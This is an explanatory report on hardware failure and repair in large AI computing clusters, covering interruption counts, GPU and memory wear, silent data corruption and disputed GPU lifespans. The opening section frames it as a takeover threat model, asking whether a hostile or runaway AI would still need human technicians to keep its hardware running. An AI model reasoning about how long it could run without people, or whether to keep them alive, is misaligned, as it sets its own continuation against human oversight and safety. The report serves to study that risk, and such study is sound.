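# Hardware failure rates and human maintenance of large computing clusters

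## Large computing clusters and how their failures are counted

A large computing cluster is a group of servers that work on the same problem over a fast network. Companies build the biggest ones to train and run AI models. Most of the calculation happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do very many simple calculations in parallel. People sometimes also use "GPU" for other AI accelerators, such as Google's TPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In September, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, planned to add 660,000 GPUs before the end of the year, for a total of nearly 1.44 million.

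Hardware in large computing clusters breaks every day, and technicians repair or replace it. People concerned with AI risk ask how long a large AI facility would keep computing if every technician left today, because a hostile or runaway AI system would run on this same hardware. Such a system would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working if the machines would stop within weeks, but a weaker reason, or none, if the machines could run for years or robots could do the repairs.

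Any estimate has to start with the parts themselves, and with what engineers mean when they say that one has failed.

### From the GPU outward

An AI GPU shares its package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data far faster than ordinary memory could. Technicians cannot replace a bad stack on site, so the memory and the processor have to be removed together.

GPUs sit in servers, also called nodes, most often eight to a server. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical arrangement at Meta, with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and two CPUs to a server, two servers to a rack, and ten racks to a "pod" that has its own group of network switches. A person can replace a server's drives, fans, power supplies and network cards, often in minutes. Replacing a GPU takes longer, because it sits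 under a heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate, and operators often replace the whole board or hand the server to the vendor.

Newer designs wire an entire cabinet to work as one machine. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) shows the layout of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, plus nine switch trays. Every GPU has 18 links, one to each switch chip in the rack. A technician can slide out a tray and replace it by hand, but removing a tray to fix one GPU also takes three working GPUs out of service. Google puts 64 TPUs and their 16 host computers in a rack, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), and connects the racks through optical switches that can route around a failed part.

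Inside a rack, signals mostly travel over copper. Over longer distances they travel as light through fiber, and a plug-in module at each end, called an optical transceiver, converts between light and electricity. The number of switches grows quickly with cluster size. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) cites a reference design for only 8,192 GPUs that has 256 switches in its first layer and 36 more to join them. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs outgrows a single building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that spans several buildings, where a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Transceivers and cables are easy to replace once someone has found the faulty one. Technicians also replace switches by hand, but they have to reconnect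 all of the cables.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a GPU leaves it as heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, pumps push coolant through metal plates on top of the chips and on to a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to the building's water loop. Chillers or cooling towers outside then release the heat to the air. One technician can change a hose, a filter or a small pump, but work on a chiller usually requires a specialist crew.

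Power from the grid passes through transformers, switchgear and backup batteries to power supplies in the rack. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs at about 70 megawatts, or roughly 150 with the servers and network around them. The power supplies slide out of the rack like drawers, while a large transformer weighs many tons and arrives by truck.

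The parts that fail in the greatest numbers are mostly ones a person can carry. A part's fault domain is the set of machines that go down together when it fails, and the heavy equipment at the edge of the building has the largest. A dead transceiver disables one link, but Reflection, the company that trained the Beam language model, lost the use of its entire fleet in several power events, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

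### Training and serving

The effect of a failure depends on the job. In synchronous training, every GPU does its share of a calculation, and all of them combine their results to update the model before the next step begins. If one GPU stops, the others cannot continue. The whole job returns to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and restarts on healthy machines. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of up to ten minutes. A ten-minute restart would leave eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%.

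Serving means answering users' requests with a trained model. A facility runs many separate copies of the model, each on a small group of GPUs. If 100,000 GPUs hold 12,500 copies on eight GPUs each, one GPU failure takes down one copy, or 0.008% of capacity, and software sends that copy's requests to the others.

Both patterns occurred inside one job when Reflection trained Beam by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. About 80% of the job's hardware ran copies of the model as they attempted tasks, and the rest did the training. Trainer failures forced a restart of the whole job, but they made up only about 16% of all failures. After other failures, software could usually move the affected copy of the model to healthy machines, sometimes in another rack, while the trainer kept going. Of 99 recorded failures, 89 needed no human action to restore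 the job. This is weaker evidence that the cluster could run unattended than it seems, because the broken machines still went off for repair, which could mean a reboot, a power cycle or a handover to the vendor. Without people to hand machines over to the vendor, the stock of healthy replacements would shrink.

When a model is served as several copies, the copies can fail independently, but the machines within each copy depend on one another. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) points out that one failed device in a tightly coupled group can stall an otherwise healthy request. A copy made for eight GPUs also does not divide evenly over seven. *FailSafe* (2025) traces this difficulty to the attention layers, which relate words to one another. The other main layers divide fairly evenly over any number of GPUs, but attention is split into units called heads, and each layer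 has only tens of them. If 32 heads are spread over seven GPUs, four GPUs get five heads and three get four, so the GPUs with fewer heads have to wait for the others.

### What counts as a failure

An interruption is any event that stops a job, whether or not anything is broken. A permanent failure is a fault that a restart cannot clear. Among hardware errors, Kokolis and colleagues classify a link that drops for a moment as transient, and degraded hardware that the vendor must repair or replace as permanent. The distinction matters greatly in an unstaffed facility because software can handle most transient errors but can only avoid permanent ones. Some parts also slow down without stopping. *MCCL* (2026) describes these "gray failures" as harder to detect than outright stops, and they can slow training for thousands of steps without being counted as interruptions.

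The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the operating time, and its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF). Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours for the H100, derived from the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run. A year has 8,760 hours, so the annual rate is 8,760 / 50,000, or 17.5 failures per 100 GPUs. The same data give 140 failures per 100 eight-GPU servers. Both rates count interruptions, including those caused by software faults, so they don't measure how many GPUs had to be discarded. An annual rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unit and event it counts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) quotes IBM's figure of 2 to 5% a month for hardware failures in its AI clusters, and many of those failures required help from the vendor.

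An MTBF of 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, describes a GPU's risk of failure at one stage of its life, not how long it will last. Similarly, about one in a thousand thirty-year-olds dies within a year. That rate gives an "MTBF" of a thousand years, far longer than anyone lives, because it reflects only the risk at age thirty.

Engineers use a bathtub curve to show how a product's failure rate changes over its life. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, divides the curve into three periods. New equipment fails at a high rate that falls quickly, typically over several weeks to a few months, as manufacturing and installation faults come to light. The rate then stays roughly constant for a long period before rising again as materials wear out. Few products have a curve based on measured rates because, as Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* notes,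 there is rarely enough short-term and long-term failure data. Epoch AI took its rate from GPUs that were past their break-in period, so it applies to the middle period and doesn't show how failures increase with wear.

The drop in failures at the start of the curve is partly the result of engineers' work. According to *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), engineers cut the daily failure rate of the cluster for BlueLM, a language model, from 2% to 0.1% by addressing recurring problems such as memory errors. A facility that lost its staff in its first months would presumably have a higher failure rate than an older one.

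NIST also distinguishes repairable systems from non-repairable populations. A repairable system returns to service after each failure, with a replacement part if necessary. In a non-repairable population, failed units leave permanently, so the number of original units shrinks until none remain. A cluster is a repairable system while it has technicians, but once they leave it becomes a non-repairable population, at least for faults that software cannot clear.

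### Why large clusters fail so often

Take N units that each fail at a constant rate r, independently of one another. One unit survives for a time t with probability e^(−rt). The cluster gets through that time without any failure only if every unit survives, and for independent parts the probabilities multiply:

e^(−rt) × e^(−rt) × … (N times) = e^(−Nrt)

This is the survival curve of a single machine with failure rate N·r, so the average wait for the first failure anywhere in the cluster is 1/(N·r) hours. If technicians or spare machines keep N steady, the average wait for each later failure is the same.

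At Epoch AI's rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs has a failure every 50,000 / 16,384 hours, or about every 3 hours. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has one every 30 minutes, and a cluster of one million has one every 3 minutes. Failure rates differ between clusters. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 failures per thousand server-days on one Meta cluster and 2.34 on another, or one failure per 29,500 and 82,000 GPU-hours respectively.

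| GPUs in the cluster | One failure per 29,500 GPU-hours | One failure per 50,000 GPU-hours | One failure per 82,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

The more parts of any kind a cluster has, the sooner one of them is likely to fail. *MCCL* cites an estimate that even if each link between servers and switches lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in under half an hour.

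These short intervals are a real problem for synchronous training, but they are much less useful for judging how fast a facility would decay. A larger cluster has failures more often, but the share of its GPUs that fails each day stays the same. A million GPUs with a failure every 3 minutes have 480 failures a day, which is 0.048% of the GPUs. A cluster of 16,384 has about eight a day, also 0.048%.

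All of this assumes that the failure rate is constant and that failures are independent. Kokolis and colleagues found that the time between failures shrank in proportion to job size, on jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. But the rate varied widely over time. Over 11 months, its 30-day average on their larger cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand server-days, as a driver bug came and went and a few servers developed bad network links. The figures from Salpekar and colleagues are also hard to fit to a single rate. They counted 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that rate predicts a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but their figure for that size is 18 minutes. The 100,000-GPU cluster may have been less reliable per GPU, or the two counts may cover different events.

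Failures are not always independent. If one cause can break many units at once, N·r still gives the average number of unit failures per hour, because averages add whether or not the failures are linked. But the failures come in bunches with long gaps between them, and spare machines that would cover a steady rate of failures can run out in an afternoon. Reflection's power events were of this kind. Epoch AI leaves power outages, fires and earthquakes out of its failure rate and names such shared causes as the main remaining concern once software can handle individual faults. BlueLM's engineers found a milder form of dependence, in which machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and kept those machines out of large training runs.

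## Interrupted jobs and broken parts

Suppose a GPU reports an uncorrectable memory error during a training run. The job stops, which counts as one interruption. Software takes the server out of service, restarts the job on a spare, and tries to recover the faulty server with a reset or reboot. If the fault comes back, someone has to open the server or send it to the vendor. An operator can therefore count stopped jobs, servers out of service, or physical repairs. Each of these counts appears in published failure rates, often without a label.

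The number of interrupted jobs can differ widely from the number of broken parts. On one of Meta's research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues found a 1,024-GPU job that failed and restarted 35 times, pushing lower-priority jobs off their GPUs 548 times. One bad server can be enough to start such a loop. A server can also leave service without interrupting a job. Meta's software runs health checks on those clusters every five minutes, and after a less serious warning it lets the current job finish before removing the server.

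Even on a small cluster, the number of failures depends on what is counted. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software company Lablup, covers 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Lablup recorded 17 failure events. When it counted each affected server separately, it got 21 failures in 14 periods of downtime. The training software recorded 23 sessions that ended abnormally.

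### The Llama 3 run

Epoch AI's rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of the run, including 47 planned ones for work such as firmware upgrades. Of the 419 unexpected interruptions, Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

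Some of the paper's percentages don't match its counts. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of 419 interruptions, or 35.3%, but the paper prints 30.1%. The same error lowers its total for all GPU problems to 58.7%, although the six GPU categories add up to 268 interruptions, or 64%. The paper also attributes about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, but its counts give 77% without network switches and cables and 85% with them.

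Dividing by the operating time turns these counts into annual rates. The run used 16,384 × 54 / 365, or about 2,424 GPU-years. The 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs and HBM therefore come to

220 / 2,424 = 9.1 per 100 GPUs per year.

Meta listed the cause of each stop but not what happened to the GPU afterwards, so the 9% figure doesn't mean that 9% of GPUs die each year. Some of these GPUs probably returned to service after a reset, which clears many memory errors. An unreliable GPU could also have stopped the job several times before anyone removed it. Both effects make 9% too high as a death rate. But a GPU that broke while idle, or failed a test before it joined the job, would be missing from the count because it didn't stop the job.

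Meta needed "significant manual intervention" only three times in the 54 days, so software handled more than 99% of the interruptions without much help. Like Reflection's count for Beam, this count excludes repairs that technicians later made to servers the job had stopped using.

### Meta's 32,000-GPU job

Salpekar and colleagues published a similar breakdown in February 2026 for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 678 unexpected interruptions, an average of 2.3 per thousand servers per day, which implies about ten weeks of training. The Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions on 2,048 servers in 54 days, or 3.8 per thousand servers per day, so the newer job stopped about 40% less often for its size.

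The table compares the two jobs, with all shares calculated from the counts. A dash means Meta did not list the category for that job. PCIe connects a server's main processor to its GPUs, drives and network cards.

| Cause of interruption | Llama 3 run | Share | 32,000-GPU job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% | 50 | 7.4% |
| HBM | 72 | 17.2% | 155 | 22.9% |
| Memory inside the GPU chip | 19 | 4.5% | 8 | 1.2% |
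| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% | – | – |
| PCIe devices | – | – | 122 | 18.0% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% | 36 | 5.3% |
| Drives | 3 | 0.7% | 30 | 4.4% |
| Wrong results without an error message | 6 | 1.4% | 37 | 5.5% |
| Host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system faults and reboots | – | – | 77 | 11.4% |
| Timeouts in communication software | 7 | 1.7% | 61 | 9.0% |
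| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% | 48 | 7.1% |
| Everything else | 26 | 6.2% | 12 | 1.8% |
| Total | 419 | 100% | 678 | 100% |

HBM moved up to first place because the rate of interruptions from faulty GPUs fell from 6.1 per 100 GPUs per year in the Llama 3 run to 0.8 in the newer job. HBM's own rate fell less, from 3.0 to 2.4. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop in GPU interruptions to earlier work on specific faults and "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Part of it may also come from how interruptions were classified, because the new PCIe category includes errors that GPUs reported, along with drive failures from a firmware bug. Even if every PCIe interruption were a GPU fault, the combined rate for GPUs and HBM would be about 5 per 100 GPUs per year, compared with 9 in the Llama 3 run.

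Isolating a bad GPU reduces interruptions but doesn't repair anything, and the cluster has one fewer GPU until someone replaces the bad one. The interruption rate can therefore fall while the number of broken parts stays the same.

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The total comes near that figure only if host maintenance and system reboots are included. The categories for physical parts and wrong results add up to 443 interruptions, or 65%. The mix was different at ByteDance, where hardware inside the server caused 56% of failures on about 1,500 servers and memory errors alone made up 39%, according to figures that Lablup reproduces.

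The cause of a failure is often uncertain. When one server stops responding, the others wait for it until their communication software times out, and the error can appear on a healthy machine. Kokolis and colleagues warn that operators easily blame the network for such timeouts when the cause is a program bug or a stuck server. They also found that adding a health check tends to raise the measured failure rate, because it exposes faults that were probably there before.

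### The 18-minute figure

At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues state a failure every 18 minutes, which would be 80 a day on the 12,500 servers of such a cluster, or 6.4 a day per thousand servers.

That higher rate is very close to the 6.50 failures per thousand server-days that Kokolis and colleagues measured on the larger of Meta's two research clusters. At their rate, 12,500 servers would have 81 failures a day, or one every 17.7 minutes. They also projected one failure every 0.23 hours for 131,072 GPUs, which scales to one every 18 minutes for 100,000.

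So the 18-minute figure may be a projection from the research cluster, which used older A100 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues don't confirm this, and they describe the figure as an estimate from their studies in one place and as production data in another. If it is production data, the large cluster may have been less reliable, perhaps because it was new. Their published test on 98,000 GPUs doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it was a single short run in which they shut down part of the job on purpose.

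If each failure loses ten minutes, an interval of 50 minutes between failures instead of 18 would raise the share of useful training time from 44% to 80%. The difference matters less for judging how fast hardware breaks, because both figures measure interruptions rather than broken parts. The 18-minute interval corresponds to about 29 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year, and the 50-minute interval to about 10.5.

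### Servers that keep failing

Some servers interrupt jobs more often than others. Kokolis and colleagues looked for "lemon" servers, which repeatedly caused jobs to fail despite the usual health checks and repairs, using records such as repair tickets, error codes and how often each server had left service. They identified 40 lemons on two clusters with about 24,000 GPUs in total. On the larger cluster, lemons made up 1.2% of the servers but were involved in 13% of daily jobs. Removing them cut the failure rate of jobs with at least 512 GPUs from 14% to 4%.

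GPUs were the root cause in 28% of the lemons, ordinary memory modules in 21% and PCIe in 15%. Network cards, power supplies, processors and optical parts accounted for another 18%. Most of these faults would probably need a technician. The 8% that Meta traced to the BIOS, the software that starts a server, might need only an update.

A few servers also caused many of the failures on other clusters. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions through corrupted or invalid results, and engineers took several hours to several days to trace each cause. On Lablup's cluster, one server had three of the ten GPU failures that came with an Nvidia error code, and another had two. The first server failed on October 20, November 9 and November 29. A reset or reboot may have brought it back each time without fixing the underlying fault.

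This concentration helps a facility with no staff, at least at first. Software could shut down the worst 1 or 2% of servers and avoid a large share of the interruptions, with little loss of capacity. But it could not restore those servers, and others would go bad as the hardware aged.

The number of servers out of service is also a poor measure of how many are broken. Over 73 days, three of the 63 servers on Lablup's cluster accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large training jobs, but none of the three had any of the ten failures with an error code. Operators kept them out mainly because they seemed slow, and gave them small jobs instead. Another server failed twice in one day, but it missed large jobs mostly because the scheduler needed only 60 of the 63 servers and happened to select others.

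The number of spare servers roughly indicates how many an operator expects to lose at once. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU training run that had hardware problems almost every week, with four spare servers for the 60 in use. Lablup's cluster had three for 60. IBM kept about 10% of its servers in reserve, and Reflection left two of the 18 servers in each rack for less important work so that its main job could take them over.

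IBM refilled its reserve by repairing servers or adding new ones. On Lablup's cluster, a 60-server job could not start when four servers were missing. In one case the hardware had already been replaced, but nobody had renewed the GPU software licenses, so the job failed to restart for hours.

### Comparing failure rates

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of IBM's servers crashed each month on average over two years, and 5% at worst. These often-quoted figures are for servers, not GPUs. The average is equivalent to 24 crashes per 100 servers per year, or 3 per 100 GPUs, with eight GPUs per server.

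Most of these crashes were serious, and the main cause was failure of the board that holds the GPUs, followed by failures of the links or switches between GPUs. In both cases IBM had to take the server out of the cluster, and the vendor usually repaired or replaced it. IBM's staff could replace failed memory modules themselves, which was quicker. A failed GPU board idles all eight GPUs in its server, so 3 crashes per 100 GPUs can put 24 GPUs out of service.

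IBM counted milder faults separately. The most common was a PCIe connection that dropped to a lower speed, and a reset fixed at least 95% of those. Some parts broke without crashing anything. During one job on 768 GPUs, a fault in a server's power hardware made the server cut the power to each of its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150, and the whole job ran almost three times slower. A count of crashes or interruptions would miss that fault.

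Figures from other clusters vary widely. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites two older cases. BLOOM, a language model trained on 384 GPUs, had one or two GPU failures a week, and Meta's OPT had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs. More recently, the pretraining run in *Beam Model Technical Report* restarted 103 times in 20.2 days on 6,144 GPUs. The next table converts these figures to the same unit.

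| Cluster or training run | What the operator counted | Events per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 992 A100s | Interruptions | more than 100 |
| BLOOM, 384 GPUs | GPU failures | 14 to 27 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | Unexpected interruptions | 17 |
| Meta's larger research cluster, A100s | Job failures linked to infrastructure | 30 |
| Meta's smaller research cluster, A100s | Job failures linked to infrastructure | 11 |
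| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Unexpected interruptions | 10 |
| Beam, 6,144 GB300s | Restarts of the whole job | 30 |
| Lablup's cluster, 504 B200s | Failure events | 22 |
| IBM's cluster, A100s | Server crashes | 3 |

The rates don't fall steadily with newer chips. Beam ran on the newest GPUs in the table, yet it restarted about as often for its size as jobs on Meta's larger A100 cluster. Software problems, such as login credentials that expired during the run, caused some of its restarts. Reflection concluded that how often the run was interrupted depended more on the cluster than on its training software. Lablup's rate is based on only 17 events, so chance could easily have halved or nearly doubled it.

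Two Nvidia engineers, Hoffman and Smith (2026), use a round number to illustrate scale in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*. They point out that a failure rate of 0.01% means daily failures once a fleet has more than 10,000 GPUs. If this is a daily rate, it would be 3.7 failures per 100 GPUs per year, which is close to IBM's figure, but it is not a measurement.

### How many interruptions need a repair

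None of these operators followed each interruption through to a repair, so the share that needs a technician has to come from indirect evidence.

Lablup's cluster comes closest to a direct count of replacements. Ten of its 17 failure events carried Nvidia error codes, and Lablup lists a restart, reset or reboot as the remedy for each code. Lablup also reports replacing one GPU that its server no longer recognized. The GPU had produced no fatal error code, though its memory had needed more and more corrections over the preceding weeks. One replacement for 17 events is 6%, but with so few events the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%, even if Lablup mentioned every replacement.

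The error codes also don't reliably show whether a part is broken. For a GPU that has lost its connection to the server, Lablup recommends a reboot in one place and a call to support in another. Both can be right, since a temporary fault and a broken part can cause the same symptom.

IBM's crash rate gives a second estimate of the share of interruptions that lead to a physical repair. IBM had 24 crashes per 100 servers per year, and nearly all of them seem to have needed a physical repair. Meta's clusters had between 84 and 237 interruptions per 100 servers per year. If Meta's servers needed repairs as often as IBM's, between 10% and 29% of the interruptions would have led to one. This estimate compares companies with different hardware and ways of counting. It also leaves out parts that broke without crashing a server, and including them would raise the share.

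Kokolis and colleagues report that technicians replaced GPUs about three times as often on Meta's larger research cluster as on the smaller one, and that the larger cluster's failure rate was 2.8 times as high. Physical repairs therefore seem to rise roughly in proportion to interruptions, at least between two clusters of the same design. The comparison gives only a ratio, not the number of GPUs replaced.

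The best available estimate is that 10 to 30% of interruptions need a physical repair. At the interruption rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, that would be about one to three repairs per 100 GPUs per year. Lablup's figure of 6% is below the 10 to 30% range, but its margin of error covers nearly all of that range. The evidence is weak because it depends on one replaced GPU and on a comparison between IBM's A100 servers and Meta's clusters, and neither covers hardware near the end of its life.

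## How GPUs and their memory wear out

Whether a cluster will need more repairs as it gets older depends on what breaks its GPUs. Some physical processes damage a chip gradually, so an old chip is more likely to fail than a new one. Others happen at random and are equally likely at any age.

### Cracks, moving atoms and flipped bits

A GPU heats up when a job starts and cools down when the job stops. For the same rise in temperature, the board underneath expands several times as much as the silicon chip, which strains the solder joints between them. Over many cycles, small cracks form and grow until a joint loses contact. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) adds thousands of much smaller joints, because each stack is several memory chips piled on top of one another. Heat from the lower chips has to pass through the upper ones to escape.

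Engineers estimate how long solder will last with the Coffin–Manson relation:

N = C / ΔT^q

N is the number of heating and cooling cycles before failure, ΔT is the temperature swing in each cycle, and C and q come from tests. For solder, q is about 2, so a joint lasts about four times as many cycles when the swing is halved. A GPU that runs steadily for months therefore strains its joints less than one whose jobs keep crashing.

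Steady running gives no protection against electromigration. The current in a chip's thinnest copper wires is so dense that the moving electrons push metal atoms along with them. Gaps open where atoms leave and can eventually cut the wire, while atoms that pile up elsewhere can cause a short circuit. Black's equation gives the typical time to failure:

t = A × J^(−n) × e^(E/kT)

J is the current density, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A, n and the activation energy E come from tests. With an activation energy of 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper wiring, a wire at 70°C lasts about 40% as long as the same wire at 60°C.

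Transistors also slow down with age, because the voltage across their thin insulating layer gradually traps electric charge there. Chip makers leave some slack in the clock speed to allow for this. Once the slack runs out, a signal can arrive too late and cause the chip to compute a wrong answer, sometimes without any error message. Running the chip at a lower speed can make it usable again for a while. If the insulating layer breaks down completely, the damage is permanent.

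Particle strikes usually do no lasting damage. Neutrons from cosmic rays, or alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the packaging, can release enough charge to flip a stored bit, but writing new data to the same location corrects the error. The risk stays about the same throughout a GPU's life and grows with the amount of memory. GPU memory stores extra bits, called an error-correcting code, that let the GPU correct one flipped bit in a block of data and detect two. The GPU cannot correct a double-bit error, so it ends the program that was using the data.

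### Memory errors on three supercomputers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, found that errors were spread unevenly across GPUs and over time in the logs of 10,693 GPUs, nearly all of them A100s, on the supercomputers Delta, Polaris and Perlmutter. Fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs on each machine had any double-bit errors. Polaris logged 39,144 of them in a single day, although about two thirds of its days had none. A few damaged spots that repeatedly cause errors would explain this better than particle strikes from cosmic rays, which would spread errors fairly evenly.

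Such bursts make one cluster's error rate a poor guide to another's. The rate of double-bit errors on Polaris was about 2,600 times the rate on Delta. Zhu and colleagues found no strong link between errors and temperature, power draw or how heavily the GPUs were used. This doesn't rule out wear, because the logs cover only about a year on each machine, and temperatures within one well-cooled machine may not vary enough to show an effect.

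### A100 and H100 GPUs compared

In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) followed 448 A100s on Delta for 895 days and 608 H100s on a sister system for 146 days. Both groups were liquid-cooled, averaged about 40°C, and were busy about half the time or slightly less.

An H100 had an uncorrectable memory error every 88,768 hours on average, and an A100 every 283,271 hours, 3.2 times as long. That would be about 10 errors a year per 100 H100s and 3 per 100 A100s. Most of the gap comes from the amount of memory, since each H100 had 96 gigabytes and each A100 had 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's time between errors was only 24% shorter. Cui and colleagues suggest that the H100's memory may be more vulnerable because it uses a lower signal voltage and has more stacks to cool.

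The H100s had only 24 of these errors, and the A100s had 34. With counts this small, chance alone could explain the 24% gap per gigabyte, but probably not the 3.2-fold difference per GPU. The H100s were also in their first months of regular service, when hardware often has more faults.

After 59% of the H100 errors, the GPU could replace the faulty row of memory with a spare one. In another 33% of cases this failed, but the GPU ended the affected job and stopped using the faulty area. In the remaining 8%, the GPU could not contain the error and was unusable until it was reset. The GPU therefore stayed usable after 92% of the errors, but every job that hit one failed. One server was back two minutes after its error, while another was unavailable for 19 hours.

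Restarting the job on the same hardware resolves some failures without a reset. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which this resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, and another in which it resolved 73% of failures on 256 GPUs.

Apart from their memory, the H100s were more reliable than the A100s. The A100s had 3,857 errors in the small processor that helps to manage the GPU and 1,922 errors on the links between GPUs. The H100s had three errors in that processor and none on the links, in about a fifth as many GPU-hours. A100s "fell off the bus" ten times, meaning that the server lost contact with the GPU. Loose connections often cause this, as do contacts that fail after many heating and cooling cycles. No H100 fell off the bus, perhaps because these H100s share a module with their main processor and have fewer separate connections.

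Very few errors led to a replacement. The A100s had 14,821 serious errors, but operators replaced only four of the GPUs, all because they would no longer start. They replaced two H100s, both after memory errors that the GPU could not repair. The annual replacement rates are

A100: 4 / (448 × 895 / 365) = 0.36%
H100: 2 / (608 × 146 / 365) = 0.82%.

Errors on Delta were about ten times as frequent during initial testing as afterwards. Over the following two and a half years, the A100s' error rate rose and fell without a clear trend. This matches the first two periods of the bathtub curve, with no sign yet of the third.

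### Wrong results without an error message

Silent data corruption happens when faulty hardware gives a wrong result without raising an error. Error-correcting codes protect stored data, but they generally don't check the GPU's arithmetic. A defective or aged circuit may fail only on certain numbers or at certain temperatures, so it can pass ordinary health checks.

The seven servers that caused 37 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job had faults of this kind, or produced invalid values like the result of dividing zero by zero. Salpekar and colleagues describe one case in which 32 neighboring parameters, out of the model's 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers traced those parameters to the server that had held them and identified the fault with diagnostic tools. They also built a tool that runs the same training steps on a server several times with all randomness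 removed, so any difference in the results points to faulty hardware.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) estimates one case every one to two weeks in large training runs. The Llama 3 run fits that estimate, with six cases, or one every nine days. Meta's larger job had one every two days on twice as many GPUs, but that count includes the invalid values, which are easier to notice.

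An unattended cluster might therefore compute wrongly for some time before it stops. When a GPU crashes, software can detect it and switch to another machine, but a GPU that silently corrupts its results stays in service. In synchronous training, its errors enter the next update and can reach every copy of the model. When a cluster serves users, the damage stays within one copy but can be hard to see. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* that random bit flips can seriously degrade a model's text even when the model appears resilient by its accuracy scores. The bit flips did more harm on tasks that require complex reasoning.

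Even a logged error can persist if nothing responds to it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, reports a memory error that lasted 17 days during testing because no monitoring was in place to trigger a reset.

Meta's engineers found their faulty servers by comparing results and running tests. A capable AI system could do the same and then shut those servers down without human help. It would have to use part of its computing capacity to repeat calculations, and it could make mistakes if the checks ran on faulty hardware.

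### The dispute over useful life

The claim that data-center GPUs last only one to three years comes from a single anonymous source. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributes it to an unnamed Google architect, quoted on social media by an investor who goes by Tech Fund. The architect expected a lifespan of "three years at most" under constant heavy use. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) and BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeat the quote, so they add no evidence.

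In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the blogger Sean Goedecke tried to trace the quote and concluded that it probably came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions. He points out that such experts have a reason to sound confident, and that someone who knew Google's actual failure rate would probably have given it.

The 9% annual rate from the Llama 3 interruptions, which people also cite as evidence that GPUs wear out quickly, would leave about three quarters of the GPUs working after three years even if every interruption were a permanent failure.

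The evidence for longer lives is more varied, but much of it is also anecdotal. Goedecke cites Google's statement that it had eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization", and a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud division that Amazon had never retired an A100 server. Google's statement leaves out how many TPUs of the same age had already failed. Amazon could have replaced individual GPUs many times without retiring a server.

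Goedecke also mentions an online comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or less than 4% a year. His best evidence comes from supercomputers, including Titan, where more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest positions survived for three years.

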